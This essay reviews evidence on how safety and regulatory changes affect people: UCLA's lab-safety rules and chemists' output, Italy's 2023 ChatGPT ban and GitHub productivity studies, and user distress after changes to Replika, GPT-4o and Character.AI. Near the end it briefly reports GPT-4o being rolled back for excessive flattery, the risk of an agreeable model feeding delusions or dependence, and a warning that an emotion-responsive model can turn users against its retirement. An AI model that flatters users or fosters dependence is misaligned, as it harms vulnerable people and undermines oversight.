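| Chance of using a dangerous chemical new to UCLA in a given year | −17 points | −33 to −2 points |
| Chance of using a safe chemical new to UCLA in a given year | +5 points | −7 to +18 points |

The fall in new dangerous chemicals is about 40 percent of the average, which suggests that these labs became warier of substances that neither they nor their colleagues had handled before. The effect on flammable chemicals was largest in 2013 and 2014, after the settlement, and had faded by the end of the period.

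Galasso and colleagues also used a language model to convert each paper's abstract into a list of numbers, and measured how similar each paper was to the average of its lab's papers from before the accident. Overall, this similarity didn't change significantly for high-hazard labs. But among papers in which every listed chemical was dangerous, it rose by 0.115 relative to other wet labs. For scale, one UCLA chemist's later papers ranged from 0.55, for a paper on an unrelated antiviral drug, to 0.86, for one on a subject he had studied for years. So the labs seem to have kept doing hazardous research, but mostly of kinds they already knew.

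This evidence is weaker than the significance tests suggest, because it depends on eight labs. The paper's text describes the result for flammable chemicals as significant at the 1 percent level, but the standard error implies a level of about 5 percent. Also, labs chosen because they used dangerous chemicals unusually often before 2009 would tend to use them less afterwards even without new rules, just as states with unusually high OxyContin misuse in one survey tended to have less in the next. This tendency would not easily explain why use of flammable chemicals later recovered.

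The rules were meant to produce some of this change. If a lab can answer the same question with a safer chemical, nothing is lost. But a chemist who avoids an unfamiliar compound may also miss a discovery, and it could take decades for anyone to notice that it was missed. Gibson and colleagues describe a simpler and probably wholly beneficial response, in which several researchers threw away hazardous chemicals they no longer used rather than write procedures for them.

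### Losses that don't appear in a count of papers

Most labs have more ideas than time. If the rules make one project impractical, a lab's head can start another, and the number of papers stays the same even if the abandoned project was better. Counting highly cited papers would detect this loss in quality only if it were large.

The data also capture departures poorly. When the head of a lab moves to another university, the lab drops out of the sample, and one estimate covers only heads who stayed throughout. Galasso and colleagues had no staff lists, so they counted lab members from the UCLA co-authors on each lab's papers, which misses any student who gave up chemistry before publishing. Requiring three years of activity also excludes labs that closed soon after opening, and no dataset contains the labs that chemists decided not to open.

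Researchers may also have kept up their output by working longer hours or spending more money. A count of papers can be badly misleading when budgets change, as American research on dangerous microbes shows. Congress tightened the rules on this research after the attacks of 2001, and the number of papers on anthrax and Ebola then rose. But *Pathogen Security* cites a study by Dias and colleagues in which the number of papers per million dollars of funding fell from 17 to 3 for anthrax and from 14 to 6 for Ebola. For a bacterium not covered by the rules, the number fell only from 26 to 17.

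This can't all be attributed to the rules, because the study didn't consider how the type of research had changed, and a sudden large increase in funding may be hard to spend well. Galasso and colleagues had no data on each lab's funding, but they found that wet labs had not grown significantly relative to dry ones, which is some evidence that extra staff weren't making up for a loss of output.

### Would other universities have the same experience?

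Galasso and colleagues repeated the comparison for chemistry labs at other American universities and found a change of −0.04 articles a year, with a range from −0.21 to +0.13. They call this a precise zero and say it supports applying their result more widely. The estimate is less precise than it looks, because for this comparison they counted only articles in the 105 leading journals. If a typical lab published two of these a year, the range would run from an 11 percent fall to a 6 percent rise. The other universities also had no settlement to comply with. Many reviewed their procedures after Sangji's death, but if their rules changed little, an effect near zero would be unsurprising even if strict rules reduce research output.

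Whether the California result applies elsewhere also depends on why the effect was small. Galasso and colleagues adapted Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of divided effort to a lab head who chooses an amount of research effort r and safety effort s. The lab head maximises

r − δ(1 − s) − (s²/2 + r²/2 + ρsr)

where δ is the expected cost of accidents and ρ is how much safety work adds to the cost of doing research. The best choice of research effort is then

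r = 1 − ρs

If ρ is positive, more safety means less research. If it is negative, safety helps research, for example because accidents no longer interrupt the work or because good students prefer a safe lab.

If a university starts with no safety effort, its research falls by 3 percent when s rises to 0.3 and ρ is 0.1, or when s rises to 0.1 and ρ is 0.3. A stricter university that raised s to 0.6 would lose 6 percent of its research if ρ were 0.1, but 18 percent if ρ were 0.3.

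Galasso and colleagues argue that safety effort rose a lot in California, so ρ must be small. The growth in training and inspections supports this argument, but they may not have taken much time. About 7,400 people took UCLA's basic safety course in 2012, so the 21,789 class attendances average about three per person. If a class lasts two hours, that is six hours a year, or about 0.3% of an 1,800-hour working year. Writing procedures and working more carefully presumably took more time, but nobody measured how much.

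UCLA also made compliance easier by paying for protective equipment, putting much of the training online and supplying templates for the written procedures. A poorer university might impose the same rules without that help. The effect of the rules could also depend on how a university enforces them. Watson (2025), in *Heterogeneous Effects of Regulatory Enforcement*, studied surprise safety inspections of American workplaces and found that high fines reduced employment and made a plant more likely to close, while low fines had the opposite effect.

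## Italy's 2023 ban on ChatGPT and programmers' work

Italy's ban on ChatGPT began overnight and lasted four weeks, whereas California's laboratory rules took years to spread and years more to show up in journals. GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, recorded its users' public activity each day of the ban. Researchers who used these records disagree about whether Italian programmers did less work during the ban, the same amount or more. They all studied the same event, so the disagreement must come from what they chose to measure and whom they chose to compare.

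### The order and the return of access

On 20 March 2023 OpenAI took ChatGPT offline after discovering a bug that had let some users see other people's chat histories and personal details. Ten days later Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It said the company had no legal basis for collecting and storing personal data on a mass scale to train its models. It was also concerned about children, because ChatGPT did not check users' ages. OpenAI had 20 days to report how it would comply and faced a fine of up to €20 million or 4 percent of its worldwide sales.

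On 31 March OpenAI blocked access from internet addresses in Italy. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, found no earlier press article suggesting a ban was coming, so few people could have prepared for it. OpenAI restored access on 28 April, after adding age checks to keep out children under 13 and a way for people to object to the use of their data for training.

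The order concerned data protection, and its effects on work were outside the authority's responsibilities. Italy's deputy prime minister, Matteo Salvini, complained within days that young people and companies had lost a work tool. Bertomeu later said, in a news release from Washington University in St. Louis, that regulators should act only after a cost-benefit analysis and public consultation. The research on the ban covers only one side of such an analysis, because none of it puts a value on the privacy or child protection that Italy gained.

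### One event, several answers

GitHub publicly records when a programmer saves a change to code (a commit), proposes a change to a project (a pull request), closes a bug report (an issue) or publishes a version for others to download (a release). Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, used these records to study the ban while it was still in force. A year later they replaced that paper with a larger study, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024). Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, followed more users for almost four months.

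Bertomeu and his co-authors, from Washington University and the National University of Singapore, studied share prices instead. The journal version of their paper, *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), concentrates on financial analysts.

| Study | Sample | Compared with | Window | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | 8,193 GitHub users | Austria, France | 27–28 March and 3–4 April | Chance of publishing a release on a given day | About 50% lower among users who listed an organisation, then recovery |
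| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | 36,358 GitHub users | Austria, France, Spain | 27–30 March and 3–6 April | Chance of producing anything on a given day | No significant change overall or among experienced users; about 8% higher among the less experienced |
| Bonabi and colleagues, productivity | 88,022 GitHub users | France, Portugal | 4 February to 26 May | Weekly commits, pull requests and new projects | 6.4% lower during the ban; 15.2% lower among novices |
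| Bonabi and colleagues, knowledge sharing | The same users | France, Portugal | The same | Weekly code reviews, issue reports and discussions | No significant change during the ban; 9.6% higher after it |
| Bertomeu and colleagues, 2023 | Listed companies | Similar European companies | 31 March to 28 April | Share prices | Companies more exposed to AI fell about 9% behind |
| Bertomeu and colleagues, 2025 | Financial analysts in Italy | Foreign analysts covering the same companies | The ban | Earnings forecasts | Fewer forecasts, and less accurate ones |

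Bonabi and colleagues say in their summary that access to ChatGPT raises productivity by 6.4 percent and knowledge sharing by 9.6 percent. The first figure is the fall in productivity during the ban, with the sign reversed. The second is harder to interpret as an effect of access because it compares the four weeks after the ban with the eight weeks before it, and Italians could use ChatGPT in both periods. Losing access had no significant effect on knowledge sharing. The researchers suggest that programmers used time saved by ChatGPT to help others, but ChatGPT had presumably been saving them time before the ban too.

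### The 50 percent fall

The 2023 estimate is the largest and the least reliable. Kreitmeir and Raschky used four measures of activity and analysed users with and without a listed organisation separately. Only one of the eight results for the first two working days was statistically significant. Among users with an organisation, the daily chance of publishing a release fell by 1.2 percentage points, which is half the average of 2.4 percent. But the sample had only about 960 such users in Italy, so over two days this means about 23 fewer occasions when someone published a release. The 95 percent range is a fall of about 10 to 90 percent.

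A fall of half is also implausibly large, given that ChatGPT was then only four months old. Even if everyone who lost ChatGPT stopped publishing releases, the total would halve only if half of all releases normally came from people who depended on ChatGPT and had not yet found a way around the ban. Kreitmeir and Raschky thought that programmers had also lost time searching for ways around the ban, but the search would still have had to delay half of all releases.

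They found no change in actions for which ChatGPT is little use, such as adding a member to a project. That makes a general lull in Italy less likely, but the estimate is still imprecise because it is based on so few releases. When they counted releases together with commits and other output in their 2024 paper, they no longer found a fall.

### Did less experienced programmers do better without it?

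In their 2024 paper, Kreitmeir and Raschky divided GitHub users by the age of their accounts. Among those who had joined in 2017 or later, the chance of producing anything on a given day rose by 1.9 percentage points, from an average of 23.4 percent. They also reported that quality improved, measured by the share of pull requests that a project accepted.

Their explanation is that ChatGPT's answers were often wrong and that beginners could not tell. They cite Kabir and colleagues' study of 517 programming questions, in which 52 percent of ChatGPT's answers were incorrect and users overlooked the errors 39 percent of the time. A beginner who spends an afternoon repairing a bad answer might well have finished sooner without it. The explanation is reasonable, but the evidence that beginners improved has several problems.

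The measure of quality mostly measures quantity. It averages 2.6 percent among less experienced users, which is implausibly low for an acceptance rate, so it must count days on which a user had no pull requests to accept or reject as zero. Its average and the estimated effect on it are both almost the same as those for the share of days on which a user had any pull request accepted. More accepted requests would therefore raise this "quality" even if projects accepted the same proportion as before. A different version of the ratio shows a smaller rise that is not statistically significant.

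Less experienced users may also have worked longer. In a check by Kreitmeir and Raschky, the time between these users' first and last actions of the day grew by about eight minutes, or 16 percent, a statistically significant increase. The researchers say that changes in working hours do not explain their results, but if these users spent more time and produced more, their output per hour may not have changed.

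Easter, which fell on 9 April, could also have affected the comparison. Kreitmeir and Raschky left out Good Friday and the holiday weekend, but the four days they compared with the week before the ban still came just before Easter. One of them, Maundy Thursday, is a public holiday in most of Spain and a working day in Italy, which would make Italians look busier than a comparison group that included Spain. Leaving out Spain didn't change the results much, so that holiday can't be the whole explanation.

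As a placebo test, Kreitmeir and Raschky repeated the analysis for the week before Easter 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and found no significant effects. But the test is too imprecise to show whether Italians are usually busier before Easter. Less experienced Italians were 1.6 points more likely to produce something that week, nearly as large an increase as the 1.9 points in 2023, and the margin of error is about 3.4 points either way.

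Another placebo test used a start date one week before the actual ban. This time the measure of accepted pull requests fell significantly among all Italian users, and by 0.6 points among the less experienced, though that estimate is less certain. The week of 27 March therefore seems to have been unusually poor for Italians. It is also the "before" week in the main comparison, so part of the 1.2-point rise after the ban may have been a return to normal.

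Kreitmeir and Raschky also corrected for the number of outcomes they tested. The rise in accepted pull requests easily passed this stricter test, but the 1.9-point rise in output did not.

### Why the length of the window is not enough

Bonabi and colleagues found the opposite for beginners. Productivity fell by 15.2 percent (95 percent range about 8 to 22 percent) among novices, defined as the newest quarter of accounts. Intermediate and advanced users showed no significant change.

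Bonabi and colleagues suggest that Kreitmeir and Raschky's window was too short, since software takes weeks of design, coding, testing and feedback. But when Bonabi's team limited the ban period to its first week, productivity among all users fell by 8.7 percent, slightly more than over the whole month. Kreitmeir and Raschky studied four days of that same week and found no significant change, so the length of the ban period can't explain the disagreement. A longer window still makes one unusual week matter less, and it can show whether people adapt.

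A better explanation is that the studies measured output differently. If one programmer goes from no commits to one while another goes from 50 to 40, the number of people who produced something doubles, but total commits fall 18 percent, from 50 to 41. Kreitmeir and Raschky's main measure is whether a user did anything that day, while Bonabi and colleagues' regression follows the total and so gives more weight to the busiest users. Kreitmeir and Raschky also tried counts, but on a logarithmic scale, where the first programmer's gain of one commit outweighs the second's loss of ten.

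The 2025 data also seem to leave out weeks in which a user did nothing. One record per week for each of the 88,022 users would total 1.4 million over the 16 weeks, but the study has about 580,000. If so, Bonabi and colleagues measured how much people did in the weeks they were active, and could have missed a change in how many people were active.

Both studies lacked data on most private work. Bonabi and colleagues matched Italian users with similar foreign ones, and before the ban these Italians averaged 4.0 contributions to private projects for every 3.4 commits to public ones. Someone whose paid work stalled without ChatGPT might have spent the time on a public hobby project and so appeared more productive in the data.

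The two studies also define beginners differently. An account opened in 2017 was about six years old at the time of the ban, so many of Kreitmeir and Raschky's "less experienced" users would be in Bonabi and colleagues' intermediate group. In both studies, account age is only a rough guide to skill, since a veteran programmer can open a new account.

### Baselines and other countries' holidays

Bonabi and colleagues published estimates for each week, which show how much the 6.4 percent depends on the choice of baseline. These are the changes in Italian productivity relative to the comparison group, with the last week before the ban set to zero:

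| Period | Change in productivity |
|---|---|
| First two weeks of the study, in February | +6.0%, +6.6% |
| Next two weeks | +1.3%, +3.0% |
| Last four weeks before the ban | −0.6%, −1.4%, −0.8%, 0 |
| Four weeks of the ban | −7.9%, −2.9%, −0.7%, −7.4% |
| Four weeks after the ban | −1.3%, −2.0%, +0.6%, +5.8% |

Averaging these figures puts activity 6.4 percent lower during the ban than in the eight weeks before it, the same as the main estimate. Measured against only the last four weeks before the ban, the fall is about 4 percent. None of the earlier weeks differs significantly from the last week before the ban, which Bonabi and colleagues take as support for parallel trends. But Italian activity had already drifted down a little before the ban, so the longer baseline makes the ban look more harmful.

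The two worst weeks of the ban were the first and the last. If programmers were gradually adapting, the last week should have been among the best. That last week included Liberation Day, Tuesday 25 April, a holiday in Italy but not in France, where about four fifths of the comparison users lived. Bonabi and colleagues controlled for the number of working days, but that wouldn't account for Italians who also took the Monday off.

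A holiday may also have inflated the 9.6 percent rise in knowledge sharing. Of the four weeks after the ban, only the third had a statistically significant increase, of 21 percent. Ascension Day, a Thursday holiday in France but not in Italy, fell in that week. Many French people also take the Friday off, which would make Italians look more active by comparison.

These problems are about as large as the effects themselves, but the overall results of the two larger studies are closer than they look. Kreitmeir and Raschky's main estimate ranges from a 4 percent fall to a 9 percent rise, and Bonabi and colleagues' ranges from a 10 percent fall to a 2 percent fall. A true fall of 3 percent would fit both, as far as such different measures can be compared. However, Kreitmeir and Raschky's main version estimates separate trends for Italy and the other countries from only eight days of data. Their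 estimate without those trends is that Italian users as a whole were 5 percent more likely to produce something during the ban, which is outside Bonabi and colleagues' range.

### Getting around the ban

Italians could still reach ChatGPT through a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a computer appear to be in another country. Kreitmeir and Raschky used synthetic control to compare Italy with other European Union countries. Searches for VPNs jumped in Italy on the first working day of the ban and returned to normal over the next few days. Use of hard-to-block entry points to Tor, a network that hides where its users are, also rose somewhat. These data cover everyone in Italy, so they don't show how many programmers got around the ban.

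Circumvention dilutes the estimate, because people who still have ChatGPT count as people who lost it. The average effect is roughly

measured effect = u × (1 − c) × d

where u is the share of programmers who used ChatGPT, c is the share of those who got around the ban, and d is the change in output for someone who really lost access. If 40 percent used it, half of them got around the ban and the rest produced 20 percent less, average output would fall by only 0.4 × 0.5 × 20 = 4 percent.

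None of the GitHub studies recorded how many programmers used ChatGPT or how many of those users got around the ban, so nobody can work out from them how much the ban affected programmers who lost access. Assumed values for these shares can still help check large estimates. If 60 percent of novices used ChatGPT and a third of those got around the ban, the 15.2 percent fall in Bonabi and colleagues' novice group would mean that novices who lost access produced 38 percent less.

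Dilution can make an effect look smaller, but it can't turn a fall into a rise, so it doesn't explain why the studies disagree about beginners. It may help explain why experienced programmers showed little change, since they could probably set up a VPN most easily. Kreitmeir and Raschky doubt this, because experienced users closed fewer issues during the ban.

Kreitmeir and Raschky call their estimates a lower bound because some programmers got around the ban. That holds only if getting around it took no time. If programmers lost a morning to installing a VPN, the ban would reduce their output even though they soon had ChatGPT back, and that loss would not measure ChatGPT's usefulness.

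To limit the dilution, Bonabi and colleagues used only the first week's estimate, because they thought few people would have had time to start using a VPN by then. But searches for VPNs peaked at the start of that week, so the similar result for the whole month is weak evidence that getting around the ban hardly mattered.

Programmers could also have switched to another tool. GitHub Copilot, a paid assistant that completes code as people type, still worked in Italy. Productivity fell by 5.2 percent in projects written in languages that Copilot fully supported and by 8.5 percent in other projects. Bonabi and colleagues call these results similar and see no sign that people switched. We would expect a smaller drop in the Copilot-supported languages if people had switched, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

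The chatbots Claude and Bard seem not to have been available in Italy during the ban, although Kreitmeir and Raschky say they were. According to Bonabi and colleagues, Bard reached the European Union in July 2023 and Claude reached Europe in May 2024.

### Share prices and analysts

Bertomeu and colleagues classified companies by how much of their employees' work ChatGPT could do or help with. They matched Italian companies with companies elsewhere in Europe that were in the same industry and similar in size and profitability. During the ban, the more exposed Italian companies fell about 9 percent behind the less exposed ones, and the effect was stronger for small and new companies. The researchers found no similar pattern in August 2022, when the credit-rating agency Moody's lowered its outlook for Italy, so the more exposed companies do not seem to suffer more whenever there is bad news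 about the country.

A month without ChatGPT can't by itself have reduced a company's value by 9 percent. If a company is worth 15 years of profit, losing a whole month's profit would reduce its value by 1/180, or about 0.6 percent. Investors must have been reacting to something longer-lasting, or to other news that affected the same companies. Bertomeu and colleagues suggest that the ban made investors unsure how regulators would treat AI in future. That would fit the fact that the companies' values didn't rebound in the two months after access returned.

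They also found no significant change in the value of the Italian stock market as a whole. The 9 percent is a gap between two groups of companies and could include gains for companies that the ban protected from new competitors, so it is not an estimate of what the ban cost Italy.

The evidence on analysts is closer to a measure of work. Bertomeu and colleagues compared analysts in Italy with foreign analysts who covered the same company, so news about the company can't explain the difference. The Italian analysts issued fewer earnings forecasts during the ban, and forecasts became less accurate. Results from AI-detection software also suggested that Italian analysts were using AI less. The software can misjudge individual reports, but its results are some direct evidence that the ban changed how people worked. The GitHub studies had no such evidence, so their conclusions depend on the assumption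 that programmers had used ChatGPT and then stopped.

### Why these results belong to 2023

All the studies are consistent with the conclusion that the data protection order affected some people's work for a time but did not cause a large and lasting fall in programmers' overall output. Even the 2023 paper shows a recovery within days, and Bonabi and colleagues found that overall productivity was back at its earlier level after the ban. Novices in their study still seemed to be about 8 percent below their own earlier level, though this estimate is not significant at the 5 percent level. Whether beginners gained or lost during the ban remains unsettled.

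That conclusion does not predict the effect of a ban today. Blocking a tool reduces output by the tool's advantage over the next best option, multiplied by the share of people who rely on it and cannot get around the block. All of these factors have changed. Kreitmeir and Raschky's explanation for the gains among beginners depends on how often ChatGPT was wrong in 2023, so a more accurate model would shrink those gains or turn them into losses. Programmers have also had longer to build their work habits around AI, so losing it would disrupt more of their work.

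On the other hand, programmers now have more substitutes for ChatGPT. Before the end of 2023, Bard had opened in the European Union, GitHub had added a chatbot to Copilot, and Meta had released Llama 2, a model that people can download and run on their own computers. A national authority can order a company to block Italian IP addresses, but it can't disable copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

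## Safety changes to companion chatbots and their users' distress

Replika is an American app whose users chat with an AI friend or partner. On 3 February 2023, eight weeks before OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy, the Garante ordered Replika's maker to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that children could get sexual content from the app. Replika tightened its age checks and removed erotic roleplay for users everywhere. No country kept the old version, so researchers could not compare Italy with its neighbours as they did for ChatGPT.

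Researchers have mostly studied what users wrote online about the changes to Replika and later changes to ChatGPT and Character.AI. These posts leave little doubt that some people were badly upset, but they are much weaker evidence of how many people were upset, for how long, or whether anyone was better off.

### The change at Replika

Erotic roleplay was a feature for paying subscribers. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) reports that after the update, a Replika that used to flirt with its user would say "let's change the subject". The company gave no warning, and users were unsure why the change had happened or how long it would last. Moderators of Replika forums on Reddit posted links to suicide hotlines. On 24 March the company let anyone who had joined before February go back to the old version.

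De Freitas and colleagues describe the removal of roleplay as a response to the Italian order. But the order concerned children and Italians' data, so it explains the age checks better than it explains why adults in other countries lost roleplay.

Many users were very attached to Replika. In one survey, 101 users recruited on Reddit rated their relationship with Replika as closer than one with a close friend, but less close than one with a close family member. In another survey, 120 users rated from 0 to 100 how much they would mourn various losses. The average was 64 for Replika, 75 for a pet and 47 for a favourite brand.

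### Counting sad posts

De Freitas and colleagues collected 12,793 posts from January and February 2023 across every Reddit forum with "replika" in its name. One language model labelled each post as positive, negative or neutral, and another labelled its main emotion. To measure mental health, the researchers counted posts that contained phrases such as "I want to die" or "I feel alone".

| Posts | 1 January to 2 February | 3 to 28 February |
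|---|---|---|
| All posts, per day | 93 | 374 |
| Negative posts, per day | 23 (25%) | 141 (38%) |
| Positive posts, per day | 24 (26%) | 60 (16%) |
| Posts with a mental-health phrase, in total | 4 (0.13%) | 63 (0.65%) |
| Posts that mention a refund, in total | 3 (0.10%) | 321 (3.30%) |

The share of posts with a mental-health phrase rose fivefold after the change. Because there were only four such posts before it, the 95 percent range is wide, from just under double to about 14 times. Even this range assumes that posts are independent, which they aren't when people reply to each other. After the change, five times as many posts mentioned refunds as contained a mental-health phrase.

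The researchers also read some of the posts to check the labels. Of 100 posts the model had labelled sad, 65 explicitly expressed sadness, 60 linked it to changes in the user's Replika, and 40 described losing the Replika altogether. Of 100 posts labelled as showing serious mental-health effects, only 34 explicitly mentioned mental-health struggles, but 32 of those blamed the change. The automatic labels therefore overcount distress, but most of the real distress they detected was about the update.

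De Freitas and colleagues had no unaffected group of users for comparison, so they used other periods. The average daily share of negative posts rose by 11 percentage points after 3 February 2023, but fell by 1 point after the same date in 2022. It also fell by 4 points after a different Replika update in June 2023. These comparisons make it unlikely that users are always gloomier in February or complain this much about every update. The significance tests provide weaker evidence than they appear to, because they treat 26 days after a single event as independent observations.

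Comparing with other periods also can't remove the effect of anything else that happened to Replika users in February 2023. The Italian order came out on the day that separates "before" from "after", and some users may have feared that the app would close. Free users never had erotic roleplay, but they are an imperfect comparison group because some of them said that their Replikas' personalities had changed too. The company's records could provide a better comparison if they show how often each subscriber used roleplay before February. Researchers could then check whether the heaviest users suffered most, just as researchers compared states by their earlier misuse of OxyContin.

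### When unhappy people post more

Daily posts quadrupled after the update. This makes the share of negative posts hard to interpret, because it depends on who chooses to post as well as on how people feel.

Suppose a forum has 1,000 members, of whom 200 are unhappy with the app. On a normal day, one member in 20 posts once, so unhappy members write 10 of the 50 posts (20 percent). Then an update gives the unhappy members something to discuss, and they post four times as often, although nobody's mood has changed. Unhappy members now write 40 of the 80 daily posts (50 percent).

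This could account for part of the rise from 25 to 38 percent at Replika, but it can't be the whole explanation, because people wrote that the update had made them sad. Comparing each person's posts before and after the change would remove the effect of newcomers, but not the effect of regular members who post more when they are upset. The best remedy is a survey of randomly chosen users that starts before the change and includes people who never post.

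### Experiments with imaginary updates

De Freitas and colleagues thought users mourned because they felt that a different companion had replaced their original one. They tested this "identity discontinuity" explanation by asking users of various companion apps to imagine an update. Because they randomly assigned which update each user imagined, differences between the groups' answers must be due to the imagined updates or to chance.

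In the first experiment, 320 users read either that their companion had become cold and rejected them or that it had not changed. On a scale from 0 to 100, expected mourning averaged 51 in the first group and 8 in the second. When the company also offered to restore the old version, expected mourning after the cold update fell to 39. The same offer raised it to 16 among people told their companion had not changed, perhaps because it made them suspect a hidden difference.

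The second experiment, with 302 users, tested updates that made the companion more capable:

| Imaginary update | Perceived change of identity | Expected mourning |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 18 | 14 |
| Understands language better | 46 | 21 |
| Can talk to, and love, many more users at once | 57 | 40 |

De Freitas and colleagues concluded from a statistical analysis that perceived changes of identity explained much of the mourning, but the table suggests that they were not the only cause. The third update raised perceived change by 39 points and mourning by 26. At that ratio, the language update, which raised perceived change by 27 points, should have raised mourning by about 18 points, but mourning rose by only about 8. People seem to mind a change of identity much more when it hurts the relationship.

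The researchers also randomised the updates, but not whether people thought the companion was still the same. People answered the questions about identity and mourning on the same page, so being hurt by the rejection may have led some of them to say that the companion was no longer the same.

The experiments are good evidence that people expect to mourn when a companion becomes cold, but weaker evidence of why. They can't show how long real users mourned or whether any became ill, because no participant lost a companion and the questions didn't cover mental health. The Reddit posts come from people who did experience a loss, but they can't isolate the cause of their distress.

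*Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, a review of research on relationships with chatbots, describes a survey by the same team that falls between the two. Among real Replika users shortly after the update, those who perceived a greater change in their companion's identity reported more mourning and worse mental health. But people who were already depressed may have been more likely to feel that their companion had changed.

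### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

In August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the standard model in ChatGPT and removed most users' access to GPT-4o. Some users thought of GPT-4o as a friend or partner, and they protested on X under the hashtag #Keep4o. OpenAI restored the model as an option within days. It later set the final shutdown for 13 February 2026, according to The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now "significant social events"*.

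The August withdrawal was probably not a safety measure. OpenAI promoted GPT-5 as its most advanced model, and *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) classifies the withdrawal as product development. OpenAI would also have been unlikely to bring the old model back so quickly if it had considered it dangerous.

OpenAI had safety concerns about how ChatGPT treated vulnerable users. In April 2025 it reversed an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering, and it later began sending some emotionally sensitive conversations to other models. Some people see users' attachment itself as dangerous. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model designed to respond to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. The protest is still relevant to safety changes, because users may grieve the loss of a companion regardless of the company's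 reason.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag from 6 to 14 August. About 27 percent expressed attachment to the model, and 13 percent described relying on it for work or other practical tasks. Of the posts that used words like "forced", 52 percent demanded rights for users, compared with 15 percent of posts with little or no such language, but the first group had only 31 posts.

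These figures can't show how many ChatGPT users were distressed, because the posts came from 381 accounts using a protest hashtag, which people who didn't object to the change would seldom use. Lai also had no posts from before the change and no comparison group, so the study is better evidence of why people protested than of how the withdrawal affected users in general. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) covers about 57,000 posts from the same movement, about 15 percent of which were mainly about people's experiences with GPT-4o. The larger sample makes such percentages more precise, but it doesn't make the people who posted more representative of ChatGPT users.

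### A study with comparison communities

Do and colleagues have the strongest design so far. They listed 30 changes that disrupted people's relationships with chatbots between February 2023 and May 2026. Half of these changes were made at least partly for safety or regulatory reasons. For 19 of them, they analysed 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments from 90 days before each change to 14 days after. They used forums about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa voice assistant to adjust for events that affected Reddit more widely.

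Software labelled each post or comment for signs of anxiety, stress, depression, loneliness and suicidal thoughts. In simplified form, the model for each sign is

log-odds on day t = earlier trend + comparison forums + θ + ψ × (days since the change)

The odds are the share of posts with the sign divided by the share without it. The last two terms apply only after the change. θ is the immediate jump, and ψ is how much faster or slower the odds rise each day afterward than before.

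| Sign of distress | Immediate change in odds | Approximate 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | +10% | 0 to +21% |
| Suicidal thoughts | +12% | −1 to +25% |
| Stress | +6% | 0 to +12% |

If 5 percent of posts showed anxiety before a change, a 10 percent increase in the odds would raise that to about 5.5 percent. Do and colleagues found no clear immediate change, on average, in depression or loneliness.

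The effects were larger when a change removed or restricted something that sustained the relationship, such as a particular model or romantic conversation. The odds of suicidal language rose 46 percent more after these changes than after others (range 10 to 91 percent). However, the words people used about grief also became more positive after these changes, which is hard to explain as simple mourning.

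The study probably overstates the effect of a typical change. Do and colleagues included a change only if users lost access completely or there was a documented negative reaction, so an update that removed a feature and upset nobody would be left out. A fairer sample would start with the companies' complete records of changes.

The software may also mislabel posts. Earlier tests found it about 90 percent accurate, but that can still mean many false alarms when what it looks for is rare. Suppose one post in 100 expresses suicidal thoughts and the software mislabels about 10 percent of posts of either kind. For every 100 posts, it will correctly flag an average of 0.9 and wrongly flag 9.9, so only about one flagged post in 12 will express suicidal thoughts. False alarms may increase after a shutdown, when users write that a company "killed" their friend. To check, people would have to read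 a sample of flagged posts from before and after each change.

The comparison forums can't correct for this, or for unhappy users posting more, because neither problem affects a forum about films. Do and colleagues also don't estimate the effects of safety and commercial changes separately. Their results are moderate evidence that disruptive changes increase expressions of distress, but they don't show how much distress safety measures cause.

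### How long the distress lasts

The estimated jump in stress shrinks by about 0.4 percentage points a day. At that rate, a 6 percent rise would disappear in about 15 days, roughly when the data end, though the decline is uncertain. After the changes that disrupted the relationship most, anxiety and depression also declined faster.

At Replika, the share of negative posts stayed above its January level almost every day until the data ended on 28 February, though it was close to that level on 25 February, at 26 percent. The company restored roleplay for existing users less than four weeks later, so even a longer series of posts could not show the effect of a permanent removal.

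A forum can also become calmer because its unhappiest members have left, and researchers can't tell from the posts whether people recovered or stopped writing. To find out, they would have to question the same users repeatedly for several months, including those who had deleted the app.

### Character.AI's reviews

App reviews come from a wider group than the members of a fan forum. For *The Day My Chatbot Changed*, Munira and Manikonda (2026) collected 210,840 Google Play reviews of Character.AI, an app for chatting with invented characters. The reviews run from May 2023 to September 2025, ending shortly before the company barred under-18s from open-ended chat. They matched each review to the version of the app available at the time, then looked for versions whose average rating differed from the previous version's by more than 0.3 stars.

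Ratings often changed by 0.3 stars, but that is a low threshold because it was about the average change between versions. If each version had 100 reviews and ratings had a standard deviation of 1.6 stars, chance alone would produce a change larger than 0.3 stars almost one time in five.

Negative reviews contained only slightly more angry or sad language after these large changes in rating than at other times. Distress could still have increased, because the analysis covered only one- and two-star reviews. If an update makes twice as many people write equally angry reviews, the average anger per negative review stays the same.

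Some reviewers complained about content filters, but others complained about advertisements, login failures or characters that forgot earlier conversations. Munira and Manikonda did not connect the ratings to particular safety updates, and a company can change a filter on its servers without releasing a new version of the app. With a dated list of filter changes, researchers could check whether complaints about filters rose when the filters changed, while other complaints did not.

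A few reviewers complained about the app itself, warning of addiction, especially among teenagers, and advising others to stop using it. A restriction might help such people, but a study that counts complaints about updates would miss any improvement.

### Users who may be better off

People who sleep better or see their friends more after losing a chatbot have little reason to say so in a forum for its fans. Distress is therefore only part of a safety change's effect on users, and the rest depends on how the chatbot was affecting them before.

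GPT-4o plausibly harmed some users, but the evidence is thin. An overly agreeable model could encourage someone's delusions or deepen their dependence on it. According to The Decoder, OpenAI says more than two million people a week suffer negative psychological effects from AI. But that figure isn't specific to GPT-4o, and people who show distress in a conversation may have been distressed before it began.

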